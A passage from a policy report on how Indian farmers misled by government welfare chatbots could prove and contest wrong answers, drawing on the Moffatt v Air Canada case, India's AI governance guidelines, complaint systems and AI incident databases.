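| The airline was careless | It did not take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate | Test results, which the operator holds |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer | An outbound ticket bought the same day, a return ticket five days later and a prompt application | Weeks of waiting |
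| Moffatt lost money | Receipts and a quoted discount fare | A missing instalment |

After the missing recording, the farmer's biggest difficulty may be proving that he relied on the advice. Moffatt had receipts for purchases made on the advice received. The farmer followed his advice by doing nothing, which looks the same as simply forgetting about the identity check.

An oral answer did play a part in the Canadian case. Moffatt said that an Air Canada employee had quoted a fare of about 380 dollars each way over the phone. There was no recording, but the tribunal accepted the figure because the airline was best placed to know the real fare and offered no other. A caller could use the same reasoning against an operator that holds recordings of its calls but does not produce them. However, the phone call settled only the amount. The screenshot had already proved that the chatbot gave the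 wrong advice, and Moffatt probably would not have won on memory alone if the airline had denied everything and produced a log.

Operators could make it much easier to prove what the assistant said by sending a text message after each call with the answer and a reference number. The farmer might not be able to read it, but a relative or an official could. If the phone is borrowed, however, its owner would get the message and learn what the caller had asked. Keeping recordings creates a similar problem, since callers who fear being traced may avoid sensitive questions, as one ASHABot user did. Operators could let callers choose whether to receive the message and whether to have their calls recorded.

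Even with proof, a claim may not be worth the trouble. Moffatt's case took about 15 months from the first application to the ruling. In the earlier example, a day at a government office cost a labourer Rs 400 in wages, so five trips would use up a Rs 2,000 instalment. The loss from a missing pension grows every month, which may be one reason families in Haryana kept going back. A service that costs many farmers one instalment each could do a lot of damage without making it worthwhile for any of them to complain.

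Unlike Bismillah Bee, the misled farmer doesn't have to convince anyone that a record is wrong. If he learns the real cause, he can complete his identity check and will probably be paid in future. A quick correction would help him more than a legal claim.

### What Indian rules offer

India has no law specifically about AI. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), written by a committee that the electronics and IT ministry appointed, conclude that the country does not need one for now because existing laws on information technology, data protection and consumer protection cover many of the risks.

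The guidelines come close to describing what the farmer needs. They recommend that organisations deploying AI provide ways to complain that are easy to use, clearly visible, "available in multiple languages and formats" and reasonably quick. They also recommend that organisations analyse the complaints and use them to improve the product. The committee favours a graded liability system, in which responsibility depends on an organisation's role, the level of risk and how careful it was.

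These are recommendations, and the Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office, describes the guidelines as "principle-based and not prescriptive". The guidelines don't specify which languages or formats to offer, so an operator could follow them by offering a written form in Hindi and Tamil that many callers could not use. The committee proposes making complaint systems mandatory, but that would require further rules.

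Existing regulators and ministries handle enforcement, each in its own field. For farming, the guidelines list the agriculture ministry, which also runs Kisan e-Mitra and Bharat-VISTAAR. A farmer who complained about either chatbot would therefore be asking its operator to act as the regulator. Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, argues that any Indian AI law should hold the state to the same standard as business, which would matter more for welfare assistants than for most other products.

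The existing laws fit some complaints better than others. A right to have personal data corrected would help Dhuli Chand, whose record was false, but not the farmer, whose record is accurate but who got a wrong answer from the chatbot. A consumer claim would be closer to Moffatt's, but a farmer would first have to show that someone who uses a free government service counts as a consumer. The guidelines name both areas of law but don't explain how a person could use either to contest a chatbot's answer. They do recommend an official circular listing the rules that apply to AI.

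The Secretariat's *AI In Agriculture* says it remains unclear who would be accountable if farmers lost money by following Bharat-VISTAAR's advice. An error could come from the speech recogniser, the translation model, the source documents or the language model, and a different organisation may supply each one. In October 2026, the Data Security Council of India, an industry body, published a discussion paper on how existing liability rules apply when several vendors supply parts of an AI system, according to Rediff's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide For Agentic AI* (2026). The discussion paper is aimed at companies and is still open for comment.

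The government may still change its mind about a law. A new official group planned to argue for a legal framework that would cover chatbot developers, as Aryan reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (2026). On 8 October, the IT minister promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, and its themes were to include safety, inclusivity and limiting harm, according to Aryan's *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (2026). The paper was late by 6 December, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

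People can also complain through the central government's general grievance portal. ANI's *AI-HI Hybrid Model for Grievance Redressal* (2026) reports that complaints there have risen from 200,000 to 2.5 million a year, which the responsible minister attributes partly to public trust. He also acknowledged that closing a high share of complaints had not always satisfied citizens. Likewise, the millions of grievances that Kisan e-Mitra has "resolved" may not all have been resolved to users' satisfaction. The government's remedy is to combine AI with human staff, which could help if the staff have the power to change a record.

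### Warnings, error reports and incident databases

A warning that an assistant can make mistakes helps callers only if they hear it in a language they understand. It is unclear whether the major commercial assistants provide this in Indian languages, and a translated menu would not prove that they do. Native speakers could test each assistant by asking it questions aloud in Hindi, Marathi or Bhojpuri and noting whether it gives a spoken warning, whether they can report an error without typing, and whether anyone replies in the same language. The test should cover WhatsApp and phone services as well as apps and websites.

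Warnings can also work against users. A general statement that answers may be wrong does not help the farmer identify the wrong ones, but an operator could cite it as proof that he should not have relied on the chatbot. A specific warning would be fairer, such as "I have not looked at your payment record, so I cannot tell you why your money stopped." If the chatbot then offered to record a complaint, it might also reach callers who would otherwise blame themselves for a bad answer.

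Researchers and regulators can learn from individual failures through incident databases, which collect reports of harm involving AI. The best-known, the AI Incident Database, groups incidents by who was affected. One of its categories, *General public of India*, identifies a country but not a language. An entry there concerns a suspect in the 2025 Red Fort bombing in Delhi who allegedly got bomb-making advice from ChatGPT. A national investigation and press coverage brought that case to light. A farmer who waited for a payment because of a wrong answer in Marathi would not attract an investigation or coverage. Counting entries by language would be worthwhile, but a low number for Marathi could mean that few failures occur or that few people report them.

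India's guidelines propose a national database that would accept reports from individuals as well as organisations, without the threat of penalties. A government white paper raised the idea again in January 2026, according to *India's "Techno-Legal" AI Framework Aims to Balance Innovation and Safety* (2026). Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure* describes planned reporting guidelines that concentrate on critical infrastructure such as telecommunications and power. That is a sensible priority for preventing disasters, but welfare advice could easily fall outside it.

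The guidelines recommend that complaint systems support several languages, but their description of the incident database does not mention languages. They also recommend keeping the database separate from complaint systems. A farmer's spoken complaint in Marathi might therefore never reach the national database unless the operator passes it on. Operators could remove the person's name before doing so, and add the language, whether the person spoke or typed, and whether somebody else made the complaint for them.
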